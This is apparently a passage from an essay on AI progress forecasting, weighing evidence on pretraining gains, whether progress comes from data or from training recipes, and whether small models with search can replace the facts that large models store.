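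Forecasters should be careful about extending the faster trend. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The company could also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. If that is right, some of the fall in 2026 was delayed progress that won't repeat. gw treats this as the default explanation until a better one appears, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

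The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Recent models also train on more code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* ease this last concern somewhat, because open models' perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly.

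Ivanov mainly wanted to find out how much models improve when their base models don't. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's capabilities index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half the progress could therefore have happened without better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently.

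In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's series can't show what extra parameters do, because the company didn't publish the models' sizes. It could have changed the size, the data, the architecture and the amount of computation from one model to the next. Plotting the same graph against training computation, as Raschka would like, still wouldn't separate a larger model from one that trained for longer. Better prediction of code also doesn't show how many obscure facts a model holds. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments, two models of the same size had fairly similar perplexity even though one stored eleven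 times as much as the other.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of the possible causes, the training text and the recipe for building and training the model. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations per model, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

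By 2025, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold, so a developer could reach the same score with a twelfth of the computation. Better models had improved efficiency 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold.

Patel and Han use "better models" to mean changes to the design and training method, such as better optimisers, rather than bigger models. They fix the computation budget, so a bigger model has to train on less text. Their budget of 10<sup>19</sup> operations is also tiny, enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters with 20 tokens of text for each parameter.

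Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb a lot of poor text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text sharply reduced what small models stored, which suggests that the question is worth testing at larger sizes. Patel and Han also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't measure. If data drove most of the progress, pretraining could slow down as developers run out of new text, unless model-written text can replace it, which Patel and Han didn't test.

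### Do stored facts matter if a model can search?

A forecaster who decides that a jump came from stored facts still has to decide how much it matters. Andrej Karpathy thinks models store far too many facts. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he would like to remove most of a model's memory and keep a *cognitive core* of methods for thinking, experimenting and acting. Such a model would "have to look things up".

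Part of Karpathy's argument is that memory gets in the way of learning. People are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice in training, and he suspects that everything it remembers from its training documents is a distraction.

Another argument is about efficiency. Goedecke asks why a model should use the parameters that store the order of the kings of England to pick out the most important email in someone's inbox. Fetching a short summary of the kings when they come up would be more efficient by several orders of magnitude, and a model small enough for a phone could run all day. A very large model would be impractical there because the phone would have to keep moving parameters in and out of memory and might take 30 seconds to produce each token. Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of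 the wasted computation that Goedecke describes, but they still need the memory.

The cost argument is stronger than the one about distraction. If memories often got in the way, the models in *MemoReason* should have given many answers from the real article when they read an invented one, but only 1% to 3% of their wrong answers came from the real article. Merullo and colleagues' edit removed most memorised text without clearly improving logical reasoning, which stayed about as good as before. However, both studies used models that had already been trained, and Karpathy's point is partly about what a model would learn if it couldn't memorise so easily.

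Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge gets in the way of intelligence and thinks the two are hard to separate. He expects that a version of himself who was just as clever but knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb". Goedecke likes the idea of a small core but worries that, because people learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples, a model that lost the examples might lose the method too. Larger models also seem to form more abstract concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and a small model may not have room for them.

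Searching well also takes knowledge. Motavita's founding date is easy to search for because the question names the town. But suppose a biologist asks about an odd growth curve, and the same curve appears in a paper on traffic queues. Nothing in the question would lead a model that hasn't learned about queues to search for that paper, though a model trained on it might recognise the curve. The experiments on the two-hop curse fit this argument, since models could combine two facts without thinking when both were in the prompt. Search can put both facts there, but only if the model recognises that it needs them.

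On simple questions, the evidence supports Karpathy's view, since tools bring models close to a perfect score on SimpleQA Verified. But tools removed only about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on Humanity's Last Exam. This suggests that a search engine alone won't let a small model match a large one on specialist work, whether the remaining errors came from missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

The two sides could both be partly right, because much of what a model needs to search well is common knowledge. A small model can learn that queueing theory exists and what it is about, then look up the details of each paper when it needs them. The rarest facts take up the most room and are the easiest to replace with search, so a jump that comes mainly from better scores on obscure facts is probably worth less to users who have search than to those who don't. Karpathy's 2024 argument implies that large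 models would still be useful in the meantime, since he expected developers to need them to prepare training data for small ones.
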